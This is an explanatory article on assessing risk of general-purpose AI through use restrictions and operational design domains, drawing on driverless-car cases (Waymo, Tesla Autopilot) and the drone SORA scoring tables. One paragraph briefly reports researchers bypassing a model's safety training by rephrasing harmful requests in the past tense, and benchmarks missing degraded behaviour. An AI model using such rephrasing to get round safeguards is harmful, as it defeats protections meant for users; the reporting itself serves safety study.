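# Generality and safety in general-purpose AI: use restrictions, operational design domains and assessed risk

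## What generality, risk scores and operating limits are

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of distinct tasks. Chatbots that write letters, explain tax forms and debug software are the best-known examples. When engineers and regulators assess the risk of cars, aircraft and medical devices, they start from a statement of what the product is for and where it will operate. A general-purpose system has no such statement by default, so developers, their business customers and lawmakers often limit it to a named use or a set of operating conditions, and then assess it only within those limits. This usually lowers the assessed risk, sometimes steeply. The actual risk may fall less, depending on how much use still happens outside the limits and how harmful that use is.

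### Models, systems and what people do with them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with contributions from more than 100 experts, contrasts general-purpose AI with narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The difference comes from training. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how the builders of a task-specific system start with the task and examples with known answers, and train the system to reproduce those answers. The builders of a general language model start with a large body of text and train the model to fill in missing words. To do that well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can also use to translate, summarize, write computer code and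 do other tasks that nobody trained it to do.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a "system", which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. In their example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built from several models. Another company can rent access to the model and build its own customer-service chatbot on it. Most operating limits apply to the system, and the model itself remains general. Wang and colleagues still count a general model as general-purpose even after someone has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) for a single prediction task.

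People use ChatGPT for a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages sent from personal accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026), while coding help accounts for only 4.6%. About one message in five seeks information, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). In the same data, work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). These figures understate business and technical use because OpenAI leaves out corporate accounts and its coding agent Codex. Work-related requests are still varied enough that OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts them into 165 activities, from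 preparing teaching materials to analysing business data.

The mix of uses also varies with who is sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of conversations from the public WildChat collection, puts writing at 33% and practical guidance at 15%, the latter about half its share in OpenAI's global figures. People who contribute to a public collection may not resemble other users, which could explain part of the gap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that personal matters make up between 55% and 64% of conversations, with health and wellness prominent among them in all four countries. Nigerians also use ChatGPT for creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis for Urdu–English translation and religious questions, and Brazilians for self-reflection.

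Generality appeals to users because one tool can do all of this, and they don't need to know in advance what they will want from it. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and then keep doing some of them regularly. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding, but the range of uses in the independent studies makes it easy to believe. Generality appeals to developers partly for financial reasons. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a company can recover that sum more easily from one model that serves schools, law firms and software companies than from a separate model for each.

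A general-purpose tool also attracts customers its developer didn't plan for. OpenAI designed Codex for software development. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues that OpenAI staff wrote with academic co-authors, found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers. An assessor who listed its use as "software development" in 2025 would have described a smaller share of its users a year later.

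### Terms for risk and for limits

An online lamp shop might rent access to a large developer's language model and build a chatbot on it to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. A customer might then ask the chatbot how to wire a new ceiling lamp.

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm. One hazard here is that the model can produce fluent wiring instructions that are wrong for this customer's house. *Risk* combines the likelihood that a hazard leads to harm with the severity of that harm. In this case, it depends on how often such instructions lead to a shock or a fire and how badly people get hurt. Bengio and colleagues define risk in the same way, but their "hazard" also includes any event or activity that could cause harm.

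*Assessed risk* is the score or class that a risk assessment gives a system, and it may differ from the actual risk. Assessors often plot likelihood against severity on a grid. In one scheme, the Hazard Risk Index, the result is a code such as 2B. The lamp shop's assessor, working from the description "answers questions about orders", might think of a wrong return date that costs a customer money, and mark the chatbot as low risk. That score is fair for the chatbot as described, but the description doesn't cover the wiring question.

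A *use restriction* is a rule, contract term, instruction or technical measure that limits what a system may be used for. The shop could state in its terms of use that the model is only for questions about orders, instruct the model to discuss only orders, or install a filter that rejects other questions before they reach the model. These measures differ considerably in strength. The statement in the terms of use doesn't change what the model will answer, so it works only on customers who read it and comply.

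An *operational design domain* (ODD), a term from driverless cars, is the stated set of conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The ODD for the shop's chatbot might cover typed questions in English from logged-in customers about orders from the past year, with permission to look up an order but not to change it. An ODD is more detailed than an *intended purpose*, which is the use a provider states for its system and the basis for risk classes in much product law. It also differs from a use restriction, because a customer who asks about a return in Polish breaks no rule but takes the chatbot outside its domain. Bengio and colleagues distinguish reliability, which means consistently performing the intended function under the conditions the designers had in mind, from robustness, which means behaving safely across a wide range of circumstances. A chatbot can be very reliable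 when answering delivery questions without being robust.

*Containment* is whatever keeps a system inside its stated domain, together with the evidence that it does. For the shop, this could be the filter plus a monthly count of the off-topic questions that the system answered anyway. Without the count, the shop doesn't know how well the filter works. Each question counted is an instance of *out-of-domain use*, any use of a system outside its stated purpose or operational design domain.

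A narrow system needs far fewer of these measures because its design already limits what it can do. A chess program, for example, can't give wiring advice. The lamp shop's chatbot can, and customers will keep asking for it because the advice is often good. Someone has to add limits to a general model afterwards, and those limits can fail while the product keeps working.

### Why undefined breadth troubles an assessor

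An assessor normally begins by listing a product's functions and asking how each could hurt someone. A system's *task breadth* is the range of tasks people can use it for. If nobody has listed or bounded those tasks, the task breadth is undefined and the assessor can't complete the list. Bengio and colleagues call such settings "open-ended domains", in which developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

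The uses on the list also have little in common. As Wang and colleagues point out, task-specific systems for hiring, credit scoring or tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person. They therefore raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. A general model, by contrast, may write a children's story that is unsuitable for children, invent a citation in a legal document, or leave a security hole in code. About the only features these uses share are technical ones, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues consider poor proxies for harm.

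Experiments are a useful but limited way to find hazards. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Testers with little time or limited access miss many weaknesses.

Estimating likelihood also requires knowing what share of all use a dangerous kind of question makes up. One that makes up a tenth of use needs a different score from one that appears once in a million conversations, and before release nobody knows which it will be. After release the developer can count, but the shares change over time. Writing's share of ChatGPT requests fell by more than a third in a little over two years. The published categories are also coarse for this purpose, since a label like "practical advice" can cover both a gym routine and a drug dose. The lamp shop has even less information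 than OpenAI, because on the day it opens its chatbot it has no record of what its own customers ask.

Testing is the third difficulty, and probably the deepest. For a task-specific system, evaluators hold back some of the examples with known answers and check how often the system gets them right. According to Wang and colleagues, such a test is trustworthy because it has an obvious target, since the system has one job, its scope matches the inputs the system will receive, and a second evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. General models have no single job, so evaluators use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, to test broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between those abilities and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". Results also depend on how a downstream company prompts or fine-tunes the model,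 which the evaluator cannot know in advance.

Bengio and colleagues give some evidence that test results can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in other conditions. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests, for instance by putting them in the past tense. General tests are still useful, since a model that cannot add will do bookkeeping badly. But a safety assessment has to rely on passes, and an assessor learns less from a pass on a general test than from a failure.

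Writing down a domain fixes much of this. The lamp shop's assessor can collect a thousand real questions about orders, compare the chatbot's answers with the order database, and have a colleague repeat the test. Wang and colleagues make the related argument that lawmakers should generally aim rules at applications and consequences, and fall back on technical features of models only in narrow circumstances. A test like the lamp shop's is much better evidence than a benchmark score, but it covers only use inside the domain and doesn't show how much use stays there.

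### An illustrative model of use inside and outside the domain

A little arithmetic shows how far apart assessed and actual risk can drift. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real system. Let q be the share of uses that fall outside the domain, r_in the expected harm from one use inside it, and r_out the expected harm from one use outside it. Then:

expected harm per use = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

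Suppose we measure harm in serious injuries, and r_in is 0.000001, or one injury per million uses (for example, from a wrong answer about a recalled lamp), while r_out is 0.001, or one per thousand. Without a restriction, 20% of the questions to the shop's chatbot have nothing to do with orders. A restriction cuts that to 1%.

| Case | Share outside the domain (q) | Expected harm per use | Injuries per million uses |
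|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20% | about 0.0002 | about 201 |
| Restriction, all use counted | 1% | about 0.000011 | about 11 |
| Restriction, only in-domain use counted | taken as zero | 0.000001 | 1 |

The filter reduces actual risk about 18-fold, which is a large gain, but a score that counts only in-domain use falls about 200-fold. The score omits the 1% of uses that still fall outside the domain, which cause about 91% of the remaining harm. In every million uses, those 10,000 produce ten injuries, at one per thousand, while the other 990,000 produce roughly one.

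Once the restriction is in place, halving r_in by making the chatbot better at its official job lowers total expected harm by less than 5%, while halving q again, to 0.5%, lowers it by about 45%. The shop should therefore put more effort into lowering q, but an assessment confined to the domain would measure only the improvement in r_in.

The formula treats r_out as fixed, but r_out may change as q falls. A filter will probably stop idle questions first and miss those from people who rephrase until they get an answer, whose questions could be more dangerous. If r_out tripled as q fell to 1%, actual risk would fall only about 6.5-fold. In other settings, out-of-domain use could be less harmful than in-domain use. A hospital chatbot does less harm writing a limerick than sorting patients by urgency, so a restriction that blocked limericks would raise the average harm per use. The formula also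 counts only harm that passes through this one system. The customer with the ceiling lamp may put the question to another chatbot, which would leave the customer's risk unchanged even though the shop's had fallen.

With the original numbers, q would have to fall to about one use in 10,000 before the actual figure came within 10% of the score. To be 95% confident that q was below that level, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 randomly sampled conversations and find no out-of-domain use in any of them.

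## Driverless cars and the origin of the operational design domain

The operational design domain comes from the car industry, which needed a way to state where a car could drive itself when no car could yet do so everywhere. The usual definition is in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. As quoted by Ryan and McDermid in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, it names limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

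J3016 also sorts automation into levels. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, summarizes the upper ones. At Level 2, the car does some of the driving while a human stays alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone has to sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. At Level 4, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, without human supervision. Level 5 would remove the conditions, but no such car exists. Every automated car on the road today therefore has a domain, whether or not anything keeps the car within it.

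Driving is already a single task. A car's operational design domain (ODD) limits the circumstances in which the car performs that task without changing the task's purpose, which makes the car an easier case than a chatbot.

### What a domain contains

In 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published a framework for testing automated driving that sorts the contents of an operational design domain (ODD) into six groups. The last column of the table below gives example entries for an invented driverless city taxi.

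| Group | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road types, surfaces, edges and geometry | Paved city streets, no unmarked tracks |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits and traffic conditions | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
| Objects | Signs, other road users, obstacles | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians, but no trams |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles, traffic data or remote staff | Constant mobile signal |
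| Environmental conditions | Weather and light | Day or night, light rain, no snow |
| Zones | Regions, school areas, construction sites | Inside the city boundary |

Operational design domains can be broad in practice. California's permit let Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, test without a safety driver on city streets, rural roads and highways with limits up to 65 mph, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Engineers have since adopted the concept for ships, trains, farm robots and aircraft, and more recently for language models.

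### How a domain lowers risk

Some limits remove a hazard entirely, while others reduce how often the car encounters it or how much harm it can do. A taxi restricted to a warm city doesn't have to cope with packed snow, as long as the restriction holds. On streets with a 35 mph limit, the car will still encounter pedestrians, but a collision will usually do less damage than one at 65 mph. Drone regulators give some restrictions of this second kind a fixed numerical credit in their risk scores.

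A domain also gives testers a limited list of conditions to cover. Four road types, five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four speed bands would make 240 combinations. Restricting the domain to two road types, three kinds of weather and two speed bands, with the same three levels of light, would leave 36. Traffic can still vary endlessly within each combination, so testing all 36 wouldn't cover every situation. But testers can see which combinations they haven't tried, and a regulator can ask about them.

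### What happens at the edge

All of this assumes that the car stays inside its domain or handles leaving it safely. Under J3016, who is responsible for handling the exit depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already. A Level 3 system must alert the human early enough for them to take over. A Level 4 system must handle the exit itself and reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way.

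Routing software can prevent many exits from the operational design domain by refusing destinations beyond the service area or avoiding certain types of road. But fog can thicken or a sensor can fail mid-trip, and the car must then detect the change before it can respond. Stopping can also create a hazard, such as when the car is in a fast lane.

Officials can also send a vehicle out of its domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) on proposed rules for automated vehicles notes that police or road authorities may need to direct a driverless truck off the freeway onto a detour outside its normal route. If the truck stopped instead, it could block the road they were trying to clear.

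### Waymo: a domain enforced in the car and widened in steps

Waymo's cars are Level 4. A passenger picks a destination in an app and Waymo's software picks the route, so the passenger can't take the car onto a road where Waymo doesn't want it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024.

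Waymo needs permission each time it expands its operational design domain in California. Until November 2025, its cars had to stay on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose in the north, and mainly within the Los Angeles city limits in the south, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On November 21, the DMV approved a larger domain that included additional parts of Northern and Southern California, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo sent that letter to a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which had to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the new domain and a new vehicle. The commission approved the plan in August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

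Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer crashes over those miles. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

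The two sets of records are hard to compare directly because Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report theirs. Waymo's researchers built the human figure from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They then gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the human injury figure to account for an assumed 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%.

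Other limits are harder to quantify. The benchmark is the average of all local drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The mileage data are annual averages and can't be adjusted for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than people on freeways.

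Waymo produced these figures itself, using a method from peer-reviewed work that includes *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The best outside check is the IIHS study, whose researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% below, very close to the company's own result. The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could make this comparison only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their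 driverless mileage.

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets is strong, but it took tens of millions of miles to collect, far more than regulators require before a launch. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, an average driver would have about 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A test of that length can screen out a bad system, but completing it without an injury crash can't establish that the system is safer than a human driver.

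Waymo next opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, but stopped them in May 2026 after several cars drove onto stretches closed for construction. It then filed a federal recall report of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It began to resume freeway rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

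On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. According to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the workers and equipment in the zones. Waymo said the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been operating on freeways in five of its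 13 areas.

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with the sequence of events. A DMV spokesperson points out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after restrictions and fixes that followed similar incidents in May. Someone had judged the problem solved well enough to reopen the freeways, but the problem recurred within about three months of the first reopening.

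The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. These incursions had caused no harm, so they would not have changed a score based on injuries per mile. The DMV acted on the hazard before any car had hit a road worker. It could ban the taxis from freeways and leave them running in the cities because Waymo's domain distinguishes freeways from surface streets and Waymo can enforce the distinction in software. Potter reports that to return to freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

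### Tesla Autopilot: a domain left to the driver

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla designed it mainly for limited-access highways, where traffic doesn't cross, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, found in 2017 that Autopilot had let drivers use it outside the conditions it was designed for. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to those conditions. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died when the car, on Autopilot, hit a truck crossing a different Florida highway.

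Tesla told the NTSB that limits of this kind don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. This argument has some merit, since the driver can see the junction and brake, and the law generally treats the driver as responsible. But it relies on the driver's attention alone to contain the system, and that attention tends to decline when the driver is supervising automation. IIHS notes that the monotony leads to fatigue and that many drivers trust these systems too much. General Motors had also shown that a carmaker could enforce a Level 2 domain, by restricting its Super Cruise system to roads it had mapped.

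NHTSA opened a defect investigation in 2021 and closed it in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another vehicle's fault. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver should have had time to avoid or make less severe. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. These counts don't give a crash rate for out-of-domain use, because they come without the matching mileage and many of the crashes happened on suitable roads.

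In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disputed NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways. Drivers could still use the feature on other roads. In April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

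Juries have disagreed about whether Tesla is to blame for crashes involving Autopilot. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The driver, reaching for a dropped phone with Autopilot on, had run through a junction and killed a woman beside a parked car. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways and chosen not to block it elsewhere. Tesla replied that the driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and had accepted responsibility from the start. In December 2025 California's DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

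As with the lamp shop's chatbot, an assessment confined to Autopilot's intended conditions would have left out the crossing trucks.

### Why a written domain is rarely complete

A carmaker can enforce only the domain conditions that someone wrote down. Aviation has the same problem, although it has specified operating limits for much longer. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a flight envelope, the permitted combinations of altitude and speed for an aircraft. The example domain, for a machine-learning component used during take-off, covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude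 these aircraft and should have written that down, or they missed a requirement and will discover the omission when one flies.

Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that fall inside a domain as written but would fall outside it if the description had included one more parameter. An assessor might see a closed freeway lane as novelty, since the road type, speed limit, weather and county can all match the permit. But NHTSA's framework already lists construction sites as a parameter. Closures are still hard to handle because they move from night to night and the car has to recognize each one from cones, signs and flashing lights.

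Ryan and McDermid are mainly concerned with recognition. People describe a domain in human terms such as rain, junctions and cyclists, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it works well may not match any of those terms. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. A person might find fog hard and painted walls easy, while the model could find the opposite. Ryan and McDermid argue that tightening the human description will "at best" close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the model to find its actual domain and build safeguards around the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

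They may be too pessimistic about ordinary testing. We can count how often Waymo's cars injure cyclists without knowing how the software represents a cyclist, and the cars' record on city streets is good. Driving enough miles samples the model's real domain without anyone having to describe it. But this works best for common conditions. Work-zone closures are rare enough that the cars could have an excellent overall record and still handle them badly.

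Another approach is to derive the domain from records of actual operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded situation as a point in a space whose dimensions are parameters such as altitude and speed. Each point gets a score function that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance, along a bell curve. For a new situation x, the method combines the scores from all N recorded points:

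α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded points give x scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineers hold back some valid records and decide what share of such situations they can tolerate wrongly excluding. If they have examples known to lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby curves until those examples score below a set limit. The score falls gradually near the boundary, so a monitor could warn an operator before the system leaves its domain.

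Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded points for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test situations that the method admitted were inside the known domain. But with a threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of situations like those on record, it recognized only 59% of the valid test situations for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. For a safety tool, excluding valid situations is better than admitting invalid ones, but an operator who followed the method strictly would give up much of the system's usefulness.

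The method also can't add a parameter that nobody recorded, so a domain built from altitude and speed would still omit the cargo aircraft's weight. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds where data are dense, which may differ from where operation is safe. Unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay in the domain unless someone labels them as outside it. If an engineer fed it Waymo's freeway logs from the spring of 2026 without marking the incursions into closed work zones, it would treat those zones as places where the cars normally drive.

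## Drone flights, where a restriction lowers the score by a set amount

Drone regulators put a number on the risk that a restriction removes, which California's regulators didn't do when they confined Waymo's cars to surface streets. Under the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a flight's risk score drops by a fixed number of points if the operator accepts certain limits on the flight.

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2024) wrote version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which covers flights that are riskier than ordinary hobby flying but don't need the full certification required for an airliner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it with small changes in September 2025, and EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out what operators in the EU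 have to prove.

Whatever its score, every flight must meet the same target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have nothing to do with the flight. The score determines how much the operator must prove about the drone, the crew and the procedures to meet that target. A lower score means that more of the required safety comes from the place and time of the flight and less has to come from the equipment, not that the flight is safer.

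### How the score works

The operator starts by drawing the *operational volume*, which is the planned flight area plus a margin for deviations. Around it on the ground lies a buffer, where a drone that leaves the volume should come down. The *intrinsic ground risk class* depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density anywhere under the volume or in the buffer. These are the classes for the three smallest of the five drone sizes:

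| People per km² | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The class works like a logarithm, with one point for each factor of ten. Each numbered band has a density limit ten times that of the band below it, and moving up a band adds one point. Moving up a drone size also adds a point, because the area in which a crash is likely to kill grows about tenfold. In EASA's model, that area is 6.5 m² for a 1-metre drone and 65 m² for a 3-metre one.

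The deductions follow the same rule. A measure earns one point if it moves the number of people at risk down a band, which usually means a cut of about 90%, and two points for a cut of about 99%. EASA asks for different evidence for each:

| Measure | Points off | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltering (most people are indoors) | 1 | A declaration that buildings shelter most people and that the drone won't break through them |
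| | 2 | Restricted flying hours as well, with evidence that even more people are indoors |
| Operational restrictions on time and place | 1 | Evidence of about 90% fewer people, such as surveys |
| | 2 | Evidence of about 99% fewer people, which the regulator or its delegate validates |
| Ground observation | 1 | A crew that watches most of the ground below and steers away from people |
| Softer impact, such as a parachute | 1 | Tests or other evidence of about 90% less risk |
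| | 2 | About 99% less risk, in a design that EASA has verified |

JARUS grades each measure's *robustness* as low, medium or high, based on either the size of the risk reduction or the quality of the evidence for it, whichever is weaker. A restriction that keeps 99% of people out of danger but is supported only by the operator's word has low robustness, and an operational restriction with low robustness doesn't lower the score. An operator also can't combine the two-point sheltering deduction with operational restrictions, since that could count the same quiet hours twice. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Annex B* extends the scale to three points for a demonstrated 99.9% reduction, but only at high robustness.

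The danger to other aircraft has its own scale, from air risk class a, where the drone will almost never meet a manned aircraft, to class d, where encounters are frequent. Operators can lower this class too, for example by flying at quieter times. A final table then combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, from I to VI:

| Air risk class | Ground 2 or less | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
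|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Anything above ground risk class 7 needs full certification.

### One flight through the tables

Suppose an operator wants to survey a retail park with a 3-metre drone that can reach 35 m/s. The regulator's map shows 3,000 people per km² in the busiest part of the site, so the intrinsic ground risk class is 6. Manned aircraft seldom fly there, so the air risk class is b. Ground class 6 with air class b gives level V.

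The operator then offers to fly only at five o'clock on Sunday mornings, when counts show no more than 30 people per km². That is 99% fewer people, which puts the density two bands lower. If the regulator validates the counts, the restriction has high robustness and lowers the ground risk class by two points, from 6 to 4. Ground risk class 4 with air risk class b gives level III.

With weaker evidence, the restriction would lower the score by only one point, to class 5, which gives level IV. Its effect also depends on the airspace, because keeping people out of the area below doesn't reduce the risk to other aircraft. In air class c, the same two-point reduction would lower the flight only from level V to IV, and in class d the flight would stay at VI.

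The drop from level V to level III makes the requirements much lighter. At level V, EASA requires a type certificate, the formal design approval used for manned aircraft. At level III, the national regulator may accept a statement from the drone's designer. SORA also lists 17 safety objectives, on matters such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error. In JARUS's table, 14 of them must be met at high robustness for a level V flight, but only one for a level III flight.

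Rough arithmetic shows why regulators can accept this. At 3,000 people per km², the 65 m² that a crash endangers contains about 0.2 people on average. If a crash killed everyone in that area, the target of one death per million hours would allow about five crashes per million hours. With 99% fewer people, it would allow about 500. An operator who relied on that full allowance and then flew during opening hours would expose shoppers to 100 times the target risk. If just one flight hour in a hundred fell during opening hours, total expected deaths would roughly double, the same problem of out-of-domain use as in the lamp shop example.

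### Keeping the drone where it was scored

The level III score covers the retail park and its buffer. A drone that stops responding could fly on and crash among people outside that area. SORA therefore has a separate step for the *adjacent area*, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the survey drone that is 6.3 km. Because a runaway drone could head in any direction, the operator works out the average population density there. The operator also checks for large outdoor crowds within 1 km. Another set of tables then shows how robust the containment must be.

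If a festival with 40,000 to 400,000 people were taking place within 1 km of the retail park, and buildings in the surrounding area offered shelter from the drone, the requirements would be:

| Measures at the retail park | Final ground risk class | Level (air b) | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | Low |
| Restricted hours, medium robustness | 5 | IV | Low |
| Restricted hours, high robustness | 4 | III | Medium |
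| The same, plus one point for sheltering | 3 | II | High |

The containment requirement is stricter at lower levels. A drone approved for level II may lose control more often than one approved for level V, so the operator has to do more to stop it from reaching the crowd. If more than 400,000 people were at the festival, SORA wouldn't allow the flight at level II or III. Level III needs only low containment when there is no big crowd nearby and the average density is below 50,000 people per km².

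Containment can include a system that ends the flight when the drone reaches the edge of its operational volume. At high robustness, EASA must verify the design even for a level I flight. At low robustness, the operator's declaration is generally enough, though the regulator may check the evidence later. A declaration is weak evidence for something the rest of the score depends on, but the tables permit low robustness only where the surroundings are not too crowded for the flight's level. JARUS also warns regulators about applicants who expand the operational volume to include land they don't intend to use, just to change what counts as the adjacent area.

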